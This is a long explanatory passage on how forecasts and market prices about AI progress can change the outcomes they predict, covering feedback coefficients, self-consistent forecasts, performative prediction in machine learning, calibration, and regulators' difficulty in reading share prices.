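# How forecasts and market prices about AI progress can change the outcome they predict

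## What makes a forecast endogenous?

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of how capable AI systems will be at some future date, or of when they will reach a stated capability (an AI timeline). Investors, companies and governments act on such forecasts, and some of their actions change how fast AI progresses. If many investors believe a forecast of faster progress, they expect larger profits from AI, so they pay more for shares in AI companies and lend to them more readily. The companies then build more data centres. Developers use the extra computing power to train and run better models, and progress comes sooner than it would have without the forecast.

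Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). It is much harder to say how much of that spending any forecast caused, and each step in the loop from forecast to outcome can fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models drafted and researchers at the research organisation RAND checked and revised, notes that firms may spend because they fear a rival will beat them, whatever they think of the forecast. The computing capacity that firms pay for may also arrive late. Microsoft had expected to spend $50 billion in the same quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late,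 according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*.

The last link, from computing power to progress, has better evidence behind it, but each further improvement costs more. Sarma and colleagues describe a power law in which each doubling of computing power or data improves a model's performance by the same fraction. A firm that wants the same improvement again must therefore double its computing power again. Sarma and colleagues also call computing power necessary but not sufficient for new capabilities.

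### Two senses of the word

Economists call a forecast endogenous in two situations. In the first, the forecast causes part of the outcome, as in the loop above. This effect is called feedback. In the second, the forecast and the outcome share causes that the analyst cannot see, so they move together even if nobody acts on the forecast.

A forecast can correlate with an outcome without affecting it, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an engineer at an AI company sees an unpublished training run go unusually well. She writes in her notebook that AI will advance quickly next year and shows nobody. AI does advance quickly, because her employer releases the model. An outsider who later compared a thousand such notebooks with events would find a strong correlation, even though the same events would have happened without the notebooks.

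Suppose a newspaper reports a survey of AI researchers but misprints 2047 as 2037, and investors who believe it put money into data centres. The misprint reflects no hidden news about AI, but it changes what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a related distinction that the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani drew in 1954 between private predictions, which cannot cause anything, and public ones, which can alter the course of events.

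In principle, one can test whether a forecast affects its outcome by changing the forecast and leaving everything else alone. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) discusses a teacher who believes that a student has great ability. The belief contributed to the result if the student would have done worse under a teacher who expected mediocrity, but only reflected existing talent if the student would have done just as well.

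Experiments can test on a small scale whether changing a forecast changes the outcome, which nobody can do for the AI industry as a whole. In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people chose five times whether to take one box or two, and each time learned what an AI system had predicted they would do. The system always predicted two boxes for some participants and one box for others. The two groups' behaviour diverged. The "two boxes" prediction became more accurate over the rounds, only because people changed their choices, while the accuracy of the "one box" prediction stayed roughly level. So even an arbitrary prediction can change the behaviour it predicts.

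Real AI forecasts probably involve both feedback and shared causes. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey of experts on the prospects for computer systems with minds of their own. Participants said their answers drew on the current pace of AI progress, the prospect of a race between the United States and China, and US government actions that had shortened timelines. Such a race would raise both forecasts and AI spending, so an analyst who saw high forecasts followed by fast progress could not tell from that alone what the forecasts had contributed. Some participants also cited other experts' timelines, so one published forecast can change the next before it affects AI development.

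### A model with one coefficient

Let *f* be the published forecast and *y* the outcome, both in the same units: say, points gained on some index of AI capability over two years. A reaction function is the rule that gives the outcome that follows each possible published forecast. The simplest one is a straight line:

*y* = *a* + *b*·*f*

Here *a* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the forecast, such as the effects of the engineer's training run or a shortage of chips. The feedback coefficient, *b*, is the amount by which the outcome changes when the published forecast rises by one point and nothing else changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the general version as *y* = *R*(*ŷ*), where *ŷ* is the prediction and *R* can be any function. Machine-learning researchers study a broader form of the problem under the name performative prediction. The straight line simplifies real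 reactions, which surely stop being linear at some point because readers would ignore an absurd forecast, so *b* describes only modest changes in forecasts that people take seriously.

The model keeps the two senses of "endogenous" apart. Feedback means that *b* is not zero. A shared cause means that *a* and *f* move together. If an analyst collects many forecasts and outcomes and fits a line through them, the slope of that line will tend towards

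*b* + Cov(*a*, *f*) / Var(*f*)

where Cov(*a*, *f*) measures how far *a* and *f* vary together, and Var(*f*) how much the forecasts vary. For the notebooks, *b* is zero and the whole slope comes from the second term. For misprints, which have nothing to do with the true state of AI, the second term is zero and the slope is *b*. Anyone who takes the whole slope for *b* will credit the forecast with the work of the news behind it.

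An invented example illustrates the sign of *b*. Suppose that without a new forecast, people expect 20 points of progress, act accordingly, and get 20. A respected group then publishes a forecast of 30, and everyone believes it.

| *b* | *a* | Outcome when people expect 20 | Outcome after a published forecast of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| −0.3 | 26 | 20 | 17 |

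When *b* is positive, the forecast is self-fulfilling, which means that publishing it moves the outcome towards it. A self-fulfilling forecast can still be wrong, and the one in the table misses by seven points. To find a forecast that would come out exactly right, we have to solve the equation for *y* = *f*. When *b* is zero, the forecast has no effect on the outcome, however accurate it is. When *b* is negative, the forecast is self-defeating, and publishing it moves the outcome away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give everyday examples of both signs. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and they fill it.

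The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagined a sound bank in 1932 that becomes insolvent because its depositors hear a rumour that it already is and rush to withdraw their money. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by predictions of its return (*b* = 0). In a footnote, he described the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prophecy fails (a negative *b*).

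A forecast of AI progress can speed up that progress even if the forecast is well founded and investors know that their money contributes to the effect. Merton's concept of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower because it requires the belief to start out false, and Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand how it came true.

Whether a forecast makes itself true or false can depend on which outcome is measured and when. Biggs describes an investment bubble in which belief in high returns attracts new investors, whose money pays high returns to earlier ones, which attracts still more investors. The belief makes itself true for a while, but proves wrong when the scheme fails.

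### Which forecasts, and who acts on them

A published forecast can reach AI progress through at least four channels. Investors and lenders supply or withhold money. Researchers and engineers decide where to put their effort. Governments regulate. And separate organisations coordinate, in the sense that they plan for the same date because each expects the others to. The kinds of forecast differ in who is likeliest to act on them:

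| Kind of forecast | Likely to act on it | Main channels |
|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Research funders, scientists, officials | Effort, regulation |
| Forecasting platforms | Policy advisers, analysts, other forecasters | Regulation, coordination |
| Prediction markets | Traders, journalists, other forecasters | Money, coordination |
| Share and bond prices | Company boards, investors, lenders | Money |
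| Companies' own statements | Investors, suppliers, rivals, governments | All four |

Expert surveys ask researchers for dates or probabilities. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey whose median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that do people's work at least as well as people, by 2047. The same survey's date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Much of that 69-year gap may come from the wording, so the figure that reaches the public depends heavily on which question a journalist or official quotes. Surveys can also make an argument seem more authoritative. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how the philosopher Nick Bostrom used them to support his concern about superintelligence, and suggests that they may have over-represented people who already believed in a future technological "singularity". If that belief also drew people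 into AI research, it would be a shared cause in the sense above, though the link to effort is a guess.

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool the predictions of many volunteers and score them for accuracy. Sarma and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, broadly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They use such figures in a report that offers advice, mainly to US policymakers, on how to use forecasts. This is one way forecasts on a website could influence regulation.

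In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability of that event. These markets work poorly for distant events because few traders want to wait decades for a payout. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may trade to shift the public story about timelines. Paying to move a price for that reason makes sense only if the trader expects others to act on the price, and so believes that *b* is not zero.

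Share and bond prices are less direct forecasts of AI progress. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, which depends only partly on AI progress. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day in October 2026 after its revenue and earnings fell short of expectations, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Part of the worry was that AI would eat into Google's search business. An investor could have sold Alphabet shares that day while raising her estimate of AI progress, so the fall doesn't show that investors expected AI to slow down. Using a price as the forecast also complicates the model, because when *f* is a price and *y* is a capability, *b* has units and can't be meaningfully compared with one.

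Bond prices matter because the companies now borrow so much. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian news report *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24). If lenders lose faith in AI and demand a higher return, each new data centre will cost more to finance.

Companies forecast both technological progress and their own spending. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted in a March 2025 submission to the US government that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Chittum reports that Amazon expects about $220 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. A spending forecast like Amazon's is largely a plan. The plan produces both the statement and the spending, so the statement may predict well even if readers' reactions have little effect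 on the outcome. But suppliers do read these forecasts. 聯合新聞網 puts Alphabet's commitments for future purchases at $924 billion, and cites analysts who expect the build-out to benefit suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC. A supplier that enlarges its factories because of such figures makes the next round of data centres easier to build.

Sarma and colleagues see a circularity here, because the firms that invest the most are often the ones that announce the shortest timelines. A short timeline and a large budget from the same company are therefore not independent pieces of evidence.

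The channels can push in opposite directions. Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to attract funding and talent, which may accelerate development, but they say a forecast may also provoke regulation with unintended effects. They don't estimate the size of either effect. In the straight-line model, *b* is the sum of what each channel contributes. If money and effort added 0.4 and regulation took away 0.4, *b* would be zero, just as it would be if nobody had read the forecast. But if governments stopped responding, *b* would be 0.4, so an analyst who relied on the zero to predict what would happen then would be badly wrong. Whether a forecast can safely be treated as exogenous, that is, as a fixed input, therefore depends in part on the question the analyst is asking.

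## Can a forecast that changes its outcome still come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise the argument, any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. Morgenstern thought this problem affected all predictions about society but not predictions of natural events.

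If a forecaster adjusts her forecast to allow for readers' reaction, the reaction changes too. If publishing 500 leads to an outcome of 600 and she publishes 600 instead, readers will react to the new number, so it will also be wrong and she will have to correct it again. Morgenstern compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man's best move depends on what he expects the other to do.

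In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that the corrections can end. They looked for what this report calls a self-consistent forecast, one that equals the outcome that occurs after it is published. Grunberg and Modigliani studied the market for a typical commodity, where suppliers' price expectations depend on the published forecast. Simon studied election polls, which can help the leading candidate if voters like to back a winner, or hurt her if they prefer an underdog.

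### Why a self-consistent forecast exists

Suppose the forecast is of AI companies' total capital expenditure in some future year, and that this spending can't be less than zero or more than $1,000 billion. Let *R* be the reaction function, so that *R*(*f*) is the spending that follows a published forecast *f*. The argument has four steps:

1. If the forecaster publishes 0, spending will be at or above the forecast, because it can't be negative.
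2. If she publishes 1,000, spending will be at or below the forecast, because it can't exceed 1,000.
3. Suppose *R* is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Then the gap between outcome and forecast, *R*(*f*) − *f*, also changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1,000.
4. The gap starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero, so it must equal zero somewhere. The forecast at that point comes true.

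Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version as a drawing exercise. A square has forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, and its diagonal marks where the two are equal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil stays on the paper and inside the square. This is the intermediate value theorem from calculus. A forecast of several linked quantities, such as the prices of many goods, needs a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

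The proof requires both continuity and limits on spending. Suppose spending had no ceiling and every extra billion in the forecast raised spending by a billion, so that *y* = 500 + *f*. Every forecast would be 500 billion too low. With a ceiling of 1,000 billion, a forecast of 1,000 billion would come true. No real reaction is perfectly continuous, because votes and dollars come in whole units, but a forecast that missed by a vote or two would be accurate enough for most purposes.

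### Finding the forecast that comes true

The straight-line model from the previous section shows where the self-consistent forecast lies. Let *a* be 500 and *b* be 0.2, so that *y* = 500 + 0.2*f*, in billions of dollars. If the forecaster publishes 500, spending will be 600. Setting *y* equal to *f* gives the forecast that comes true:

*f* = *a* / (1 − *b*) = 500 / 0.8 = 625

A forecast of 625 adds 125 to spending, which brings the total to 625.

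A forecaster who didn't know *a* and *b* could try to find the self-consistent forecast by publishing each year's outcome as her forecast for the next year. Whether this works depends on *b*. The table compares the example with one in which *a* is still 500 but *b* is −1.5, which makes the self-consistent forecast 500 / 2.5, or 200.

| Published forecast | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 210 |
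| After one correction | 600 | 185 |
| After two | 620 | 222.5 |
| After three | 624 | 166.25 |
| After four | 624.8 | 250.6 |
| Self-consistent forecast | 625 | 200 |

Each correction multiplies the distance from the self-consistent forecast by *b*. With *b* = 0.2, an initial error of 125 shrinks to 25, then 5, then 1. With *b* = −1.5, a forecast that starts 10 too high becomes 15 too low, then 22.5 too high. Spending can't fall below zero, so the forecasts end up alternating between 0, which leads to spending of 500, and 500, which leads to spending of 0. When spending is a straight-line function of the forecast, repeated correction converges from any starting point only if *b* lies between −1 and 1.

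Morgenstern's endless round of corrections can therefore happen even when a correct forecast exists. But the reaction has to be strong, with every extra $10 billion in the forecast removing $15 billion of spending. Farming is a more natural setting for negative feedback, because farmers who expect a high price plant more, and the larger harvest lowers the price. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reports that the economist Rothschild extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to such a market in 1964. If the market was locally stable and the public forecast was exactly right, the price swung less and less until it settled. If the forecast was wrong, the price never reached equilibrium.

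Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction was private prediction, which means working out what would happen if the forecast were not published. Palacio-Vera objects that their forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe her. A forecaster who understood AI investment perfectly would still get the number wrong if she misjudged her own credibility. In the example with *b* = 0.2, suppose half of investors ignore the forecast and go on expecting 500. Publishing 625 will then produce spending of 612.5, and the forecast that would come true is about 611.

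### Reactions that jump

The four-step argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make the outcome jump. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a forecaster publishes the probability of many Covid-19 cases. Policymakers impose social distancing if the probability is above 50% and do nothing otherwise. Distancing always prevents a wave of cases that would otherwise be certain.

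If the forecaster publishes a probability above 50%, policymakers act and there is no wave, so the correct probability was zero. If she publishes 50% or less, they do nothing and the wave comes, so the correct probability was 100%. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong. This is like lifting the pencil in the drawing exercise and putting it down on the other side of the diagonal. Boeken and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the forecaster gives two probabilities, one with distancing and one without. A later section discusses this remedy.

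The jump in this example arises because all policymakers act at the same threshold. If many regional governments instead had thresholds spread evenly between 40% and 60%, a forecast of 50% would lead half of them to act. The wave would come in the other half, so 50% would be correct for a region picked at random. A correct forecast would therefore exist, but the forecaster would have little room for error, because raising the forecast by one point would lower the actual probability of a wave by five points. For AI, a jump seems most likely where one powerful body acts on a fixed rule, such as a government that halts large training runs once an official forecast exceeds a set level. Thousands of investors with different views would probably produce a smoother reaction.

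Economists have also found limits to the 1954 results in more elaborate models. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, described the 1954 results cautiously, saying that at least one correct prediction conceptually exists in most cases of self-defeating public predictions.

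### Several forecasts that would come true

A smooth reaction can have more than one self-consistent forecast. Suppose investors ignore modest forecasts of AI spending, so that spending stays at $200 billion after any forecast up to 300. Between 300 and 700, each extra billion in the forecast adds 1.5 billion to spending, perhaps because suppliers expand only if they expect others to expand too. Above 700, shortages hold spending at 800. The reaction is roughly S-shaped:

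| Published forecast | Spending that follows |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 350 |
| 500 | 500 |
| 600 | 650 |
| 800 | 800 |

Forecasts of 200, 500 and 800 would all come true, but 500 is unstable. A forecaster who published 510 and then corrected it repeatedly would move to 515, then 522.5, and eventually to 800. If she started at 490, she would end at 200. Anyone who scored forecasters on accuracy alone would give perfect scores to both a forecaster who published 200 and one who published 800, even though their choice changed the outcome by $600 billion. A later section covers whether an AI boom really has several long-run outcomes of this kind.

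The bank in Merton's story, which failed because of a rumour that it was insolvent, is in a similar position. If people believe a forecast that it will survive, the forecast comes true, and the same holds for a forecast that it will fail. Palacio-Vera uses two types of people to explain how such cases differ from self-defeating forecasts. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy.

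In Palacio-Vera's model, which includes "trackers" and "hermits", people revise their expectations after each error. An AI investor who buys chips because rivals are buying them would be a tracker, and one who avoids a crowded market would be a hermit. If a large enough share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, because people's belief brings the outcome about. The forecaster's main difficulty is then getting people to believe her.

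### When a machine-learning model makes the forecast

Machine-learning researchers found the same problem in models that make predictions about many people. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, the bank charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then retrains the model on data that its earlier predictions helped produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the study of such feedback in an earlier paper, also called *Performative Prediction*.

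A model whose predictions affect the data can be good in two senses. It is stable if it has the lowest error on the data that result from its own use, so retraining it on those data would return the same model. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce. If predictions didn't affect the data, the two would be the same.

One of their examples, with some numbers filled in, shows how the two can differ. Suppose a model predicts the flips of two kinds of coin. Without any influence from the prediction, one kind lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. For every 10 points the published probability is above 50%, the true probability rises by 2 points, and for every 10 points below, it falls by 2. If the model publishes 70% for the first kind, those coins land heads 74% of the time. Repeated retraining moves the prediction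 to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%, and it converges on 75%, just as the spending forecasts converged on 625. A model that publishes 75% is stable because the coins then land heads exactly 75% of the time.

The optimal model's published forecast for the same coins is about 83%, and they then land heads only about 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coins further from 50–50. That makes them easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. If the coins had stayed as the stable model left them, the optimal model would have done worse, with an error of 0.194. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error on existing data "learning" and reducing it by changing the data "steering".

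A human forecaster paid for accuracy has the same incentive. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* points out that she can improve her score either by making her forecast more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. She may therefore prefer a forecast that isn't self-consistent, even if she knows of one that is.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved when retraining will reach a stable model. Their condition is

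*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here *ε* measures how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. The error measure must be smooth, and *β* limits how quickly its slope can change as the settings or the data change. The error must also curve upwards around its minimum, and *γ* is the least it can curve. After each retraining, the distance from the stable model is at most *εβ*/*γ* times what it was, so this ratio plays the same role as the size of *b* in the spending example. If the ratio is below one, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

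Retraining may never settle if any of these assumptions fails. In one counterexample, the error changes linearly with the model's setting, so the best setting for any data is the highest or lowest allowed. Retraining flips the model between these two extremes, however weak the feedback is. In another, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more and 1 if it predicts less, much as in the Covid example. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0 forever. The optimal prediction is one half, which is always off by one half.

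Stable and optimal models differ less when feedback is weak. Under somewhat different assumptions about the error measure, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that the greatest possible distance between the two models shrinks in proportion to *ε*. An organisation whose predictions barely affect the data can therefore retrain as usual and lose little accuracy.

### Calibrated forecasts and their cost

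Most of these results assume that the reaction function has no jumps. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removed that restriction by requiring forecasts to be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Perdomo proved that an algorithm can find a predictor that is calibrated to within a small error for any reaction function whose outcomes stay within a bounded range.

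The algorithm doesn't need the reaction function in advance. It makes a long series of predictions and records the outcome that follows each one. Before each prediction, one version searches for a probability at which its past errors on similar cases cancel out, and publishes that probability. The final predictor chooses at random among the rules the algorithm used during this series.

In the Covid example, the forecaster can get around the jump by choosing at random between two forecasts, publishing 50% half of the time and 50.1% the other half. This works because policymakers respond differently to the two. They act only after 50.1%, so the wave comes only after 50%. Over many epidemics, a wave follows half of the forecasts, so they look calibrated to anyone who treats 50% and 50.1% as the same forecast.

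This answers Palacio-Vera's objection about the forecaster's knowledge only where someone can make many predictions and check them. Part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observed cases, so halving that part takes four times as many cases. A hospital can collect thousands of cases, but someone forecasting the year in which AI first does most human work will see only one outcome, perhaps decades later, and can't learn the reaction function from it.

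Even where calibration is possible, it may be a poor goal. Perdomo gives an example in which an event's true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A predictor that switches at random between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, and the average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If the forecaster published 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. Publishing 100% would give the same error, because the event would happen 99% of the time. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often calibrated forecasts are this poor in practice, but it does show that calibration doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

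### What an accurate forecast can hide

A forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether it influenced the outcome. Perdomo points out that someone who compared a well-calibrated predictor with the outcomes might conclude that it predicted them well without affecting them. In the spending model, however, a forecast of 625 can match an outcome of 625 whether it raised spending, lowered it or had no effect. If *a* is 500 and *b* is 0.2, the forecast added $125 billion to spending. If *a* is 625 and *b* is zero, it added nothing. If *a* is 1,562.5 and *b* is −1.5, it removed $937.5 billion.

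An accurate forecast can also do harm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, discusses models that predict whether a hospital patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and if the patient dies as a result, the prediction counts as correct. The review contrasts these with models that predict whether a discharged patient will soon have to return to hospital. A high predicted risk can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient well at home, which makes the prediction wrong, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would prefer the model that contributed to a death over the one that helped a patient recover.

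## What happens when decision-makers take guidance from a market price?

An expert can forecast what will happen if nobody acts on her forecast, but a share price has to include traders' expectations of how decision-makers will respond. Suppose a company's shares will be worth $40 if its board keeps a poor chief executive and $70 if the board replaces him. An analyst can publish both numbers, but the shares have only one price. Traders will pay about $70 if they are sure the board will replace him, and about $55 if they think the chance is 50%.

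Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, build their theory on this relationship:

price = value without the action + probability of the action × value the action adds

In the example, the price is 40 + 0.5 × 30 = 55. But the board may look at the price before it decides, so the probability (0.5) depends on the price (55). A price that solves the equation is a self-consistent forecast. Here traders, rather than a forecaster, search for it, and they lose money if they get it wrong.

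### How a share price reaches a decision

Most trading moves existing shares from one investor to another, and the company receives nothing. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012), a survey of the research, explains how such trading can still change what companies do. Most directly, managers learn from prices. A manager usually knows her company better than any single trader, but traders together may know more about its rivals, its customers or the future of its industry. If she announces a takeover and her company's shares fall, she may decide the deal is a mistake and call it off.

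The evidence on whether managers take guidance from the market's reaction to a deal is mixed, but on balance it suggests that they do. A 1991 study found no sign of it. Luo (2005), with a much larger sample, found that managers were far more likely to cancel after a poor market reaction when the deal was still reversible and traders plausibly knew something the managers didn't.

Lenders and officials watch market prices too. Share prices influence credit ratings, which affect how easily a company can borrow, and American bank supervisors use market prices when they assess a bank's health. If lenders cut a company's credit when its shares fall, selling by some investors lowers the company's real value, which gives other investors a reason to sell. This positive feedback can cause a run on the shares, much like a run on a bank.

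Prices also affect managers who learn nothing from them but whose pay depends on them. Such a manager has little reason to make good decisions if those decisions never show up in the share price. Some managers may also follow the price irrationally, although the survey suggests they probably wouldn't look at it if it held no information.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. A 1990 study by Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that share returns predicted companies' investment but added little to what sales and cash flow already explained, and concluded that the stock market was something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues reply that the market may matter only rarely, but a great deal when it does. They compare it to an aircraft's instrument panel, which usually shows a pilot nothing she can't see through the window but occasionally prevents a crash. Correlations can't settle the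 disagreement, because the same news may move both prices and investment. A later section covers studies that avoid this problem by looking at forced share sales by mutual funds.

### Why a regulator may be unable to read the price

A decision-maker who uses a price can destroy the information she wanted from it. Suppose a bank is in one of three states, in which its shares would be worth 40, 70 or 100 if nobody intervened. Traders know which state it is in, but the regulator does not. The regulator can intervene, which adds 30 to the value of the shares in any state, but she thinks this is worth the cost only in the worst state.

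| State of the bank | Value without intervention | Price if traders expect intervention only in the worst state |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 40 | 70 |
| Middle | 70 | 70 |
| Best | 100 | 100 |

A price of 70 could mean a middling bank that the regulator should leave alone or a failing one that traders expect it to save. No single response to that price solves the problem. If the regulator does nothing at 70, shares in the failing bank are worth only 40. The price falls to 40, the regulator recognises the failing bank and steps in, and the shares are worth 70 again. If the regulator always intervenes at 70, shares in the middling bank are worth 100. Traders bid them up to 100, the regulator then sees no reason to act, and the shares are worth 70 again. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because an equal chance of intervention adds the same amount to the value of both banks' shares and leaves them 30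 apart.

No set of prices is consistent with the regulator's response, just as no Covid forecast could come true in the previous section's example. Bond and colleagues prove the result in a more general model, where the firm can have any value within a range. They suggest that dealers in a real market would refuse to quote prices in the affected range because they would lose money. As some evidence that prices behave in the way that causes this problem, they cite a 2001 study in which the price of weaker banks' debt rose after an unexpectedly poor report from examiners, as one would expect if investors thought supervisors would now intervene.

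The problem doesn't arise if the regulator's action makes the failing bank's shares worth less. If closing the bank reduced their value from 40 to 30, for example, the three prices would be 30, 70 and 100.

For AI, the difficult case may be a government that wants to restrain a developer if its technology advances quickly. Suppose that, without restrictions, the developer's shares would be worth 40 after slow progress, 70 after moderate progress and 100 after fast progress. If the government would respond only to fast progress, with restrictions that reduced the shares' value by 30, the prices would be 40, 70 and 70. An official couldn't tell fast progress from moderate progress by the share price, because traders would already have subtracted the cost of the restrictions.

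In both examples, a price of 70 is an excellent forecast of what the shares will be worth but useless for the decision. The survey by Bond and colleagues therefore distinguishes "forecasting price efficiency" (how well a price predicts the value of the security) from "revelatory price efficiency" (how well it reveals what a decision-maker needs to know).

A price can fail the second test even without a rescue. In a model by Dow and Gorton (1997), a company invests only if its share price contains good news about a project, and traders research the project only if they expect the company to invest. If traders expect no investment, they do no research, so the price contains no good news and the company doesn't invest. The share price is correct for a company that won't invest, but nobody has found out whether the project was any good.

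Central banks face a similar difficulty. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considered a central bank that sets policy using private forecasts of inflation, which it can take from professional forecasters or infer from asset prices. Suppose the bank aims for 2% inflation and changes interest rates only in response to those forecasts. If the policy worked perfectly, every forecast would be 2%, whether oil prices had just doubled or halved. The forecasts would then contain no information about the shock the bank had to offset, so the policy couldn't work.

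Bernanke and Woodford found that strict targeting of this kind is typically inconsistent with any equilibrium, and that looser forecast-based rules are prone to multiple equilibria. They concluded that private forecasts may be useful to a central bank, but that it must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

### What the decision-maker has to add

Bond and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about regulators, and their model shows how accurate the regulator's own information has to be. Suppose the bank's value without intervention can be any number, and the regulator wants to intervene if it is below 55. A price of 70 then means that the bank is worth either 40 or 70 without intervention. If the regulator's examiners estimate that value at 50 and are never wrong by more than 14, the true value lies between 36 and 64, so it must be 40. The regulator needs both the price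 and the estimate to decide whether to intervene, because each alone is consistent with values on both sides of 55.

This works because the estimate's possible range, 28, is narrower than the 30 that intervention adds. With a wider range, the regulator can no longer always do what it wants. If the range is only slightly narrower than 30, the regulator can make the right decisions, but the market may also settle into an equilibrium in which the regulator makes mistakes. The regulator then intervenes too often if it watches share prices and too rarely if it watches the price of ordinary debt. A regulator who watches both prices, or publishes its own estimate before trading starts, avoids these mistakes. However, a bank that expects examiners to publish their findings may let them see less.

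One remedy is to let traders buy and sell a second contract that pays $1 if the regulator intervenes and nothing otherwise. This works however poor the regulator's own information is. In the three-state example, the contract would cost $1 when the bank was failing and nothing when it was middling, so the regulator could tell the two apart even though the share price was 70 in both. The intervention must be an action that everyone can observe and verify, such as a change in interest rates. Bond and colleagues note that the market in federal funds futures, where traders bet on the US central bank's interest rate, already serves this purpose. A later section covers a different tool, contracts on what would follow each possible decision.

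A public promise to follow a fixed rule based on the price helps less. It ensures that an equilibrium exists, but only if every state of the bank has a different price. To keep the prices different, the regulator has to act against its own preference over a range of bank values at least as wide as the amount that intervention adds to the bank's value, which is 30 here.

All of these results assume that traders know the bank's true condition and that the price reflects what they know. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, argue that a government's reliance on prices may also weaken traders' incentive to trade on what they know. The 2012 survey adds that a decision-maker who could make prices more informative by promising to ignore them would still prefer to give them some weight, because otherwise the decision-maker would not benefit from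 the added information.

### Trading to provoke a decision

If managers act on prices, a trader can try to make money by misleading them. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), as described in the survey by Bond and colleagues, showed how a short seller can do this by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back for less. Suppose a company is worth 100 a share with a promising project and 90 without it. A speculator who knows nothing about the project sells heavily, at an average price of 97. The manager takes the falling price as a sign that traders have bad news and cancels the project. The cancellation lowers the value of the shares to 90, so the false forecast implied by her selling comes true and she makes an average of 7 on each share.

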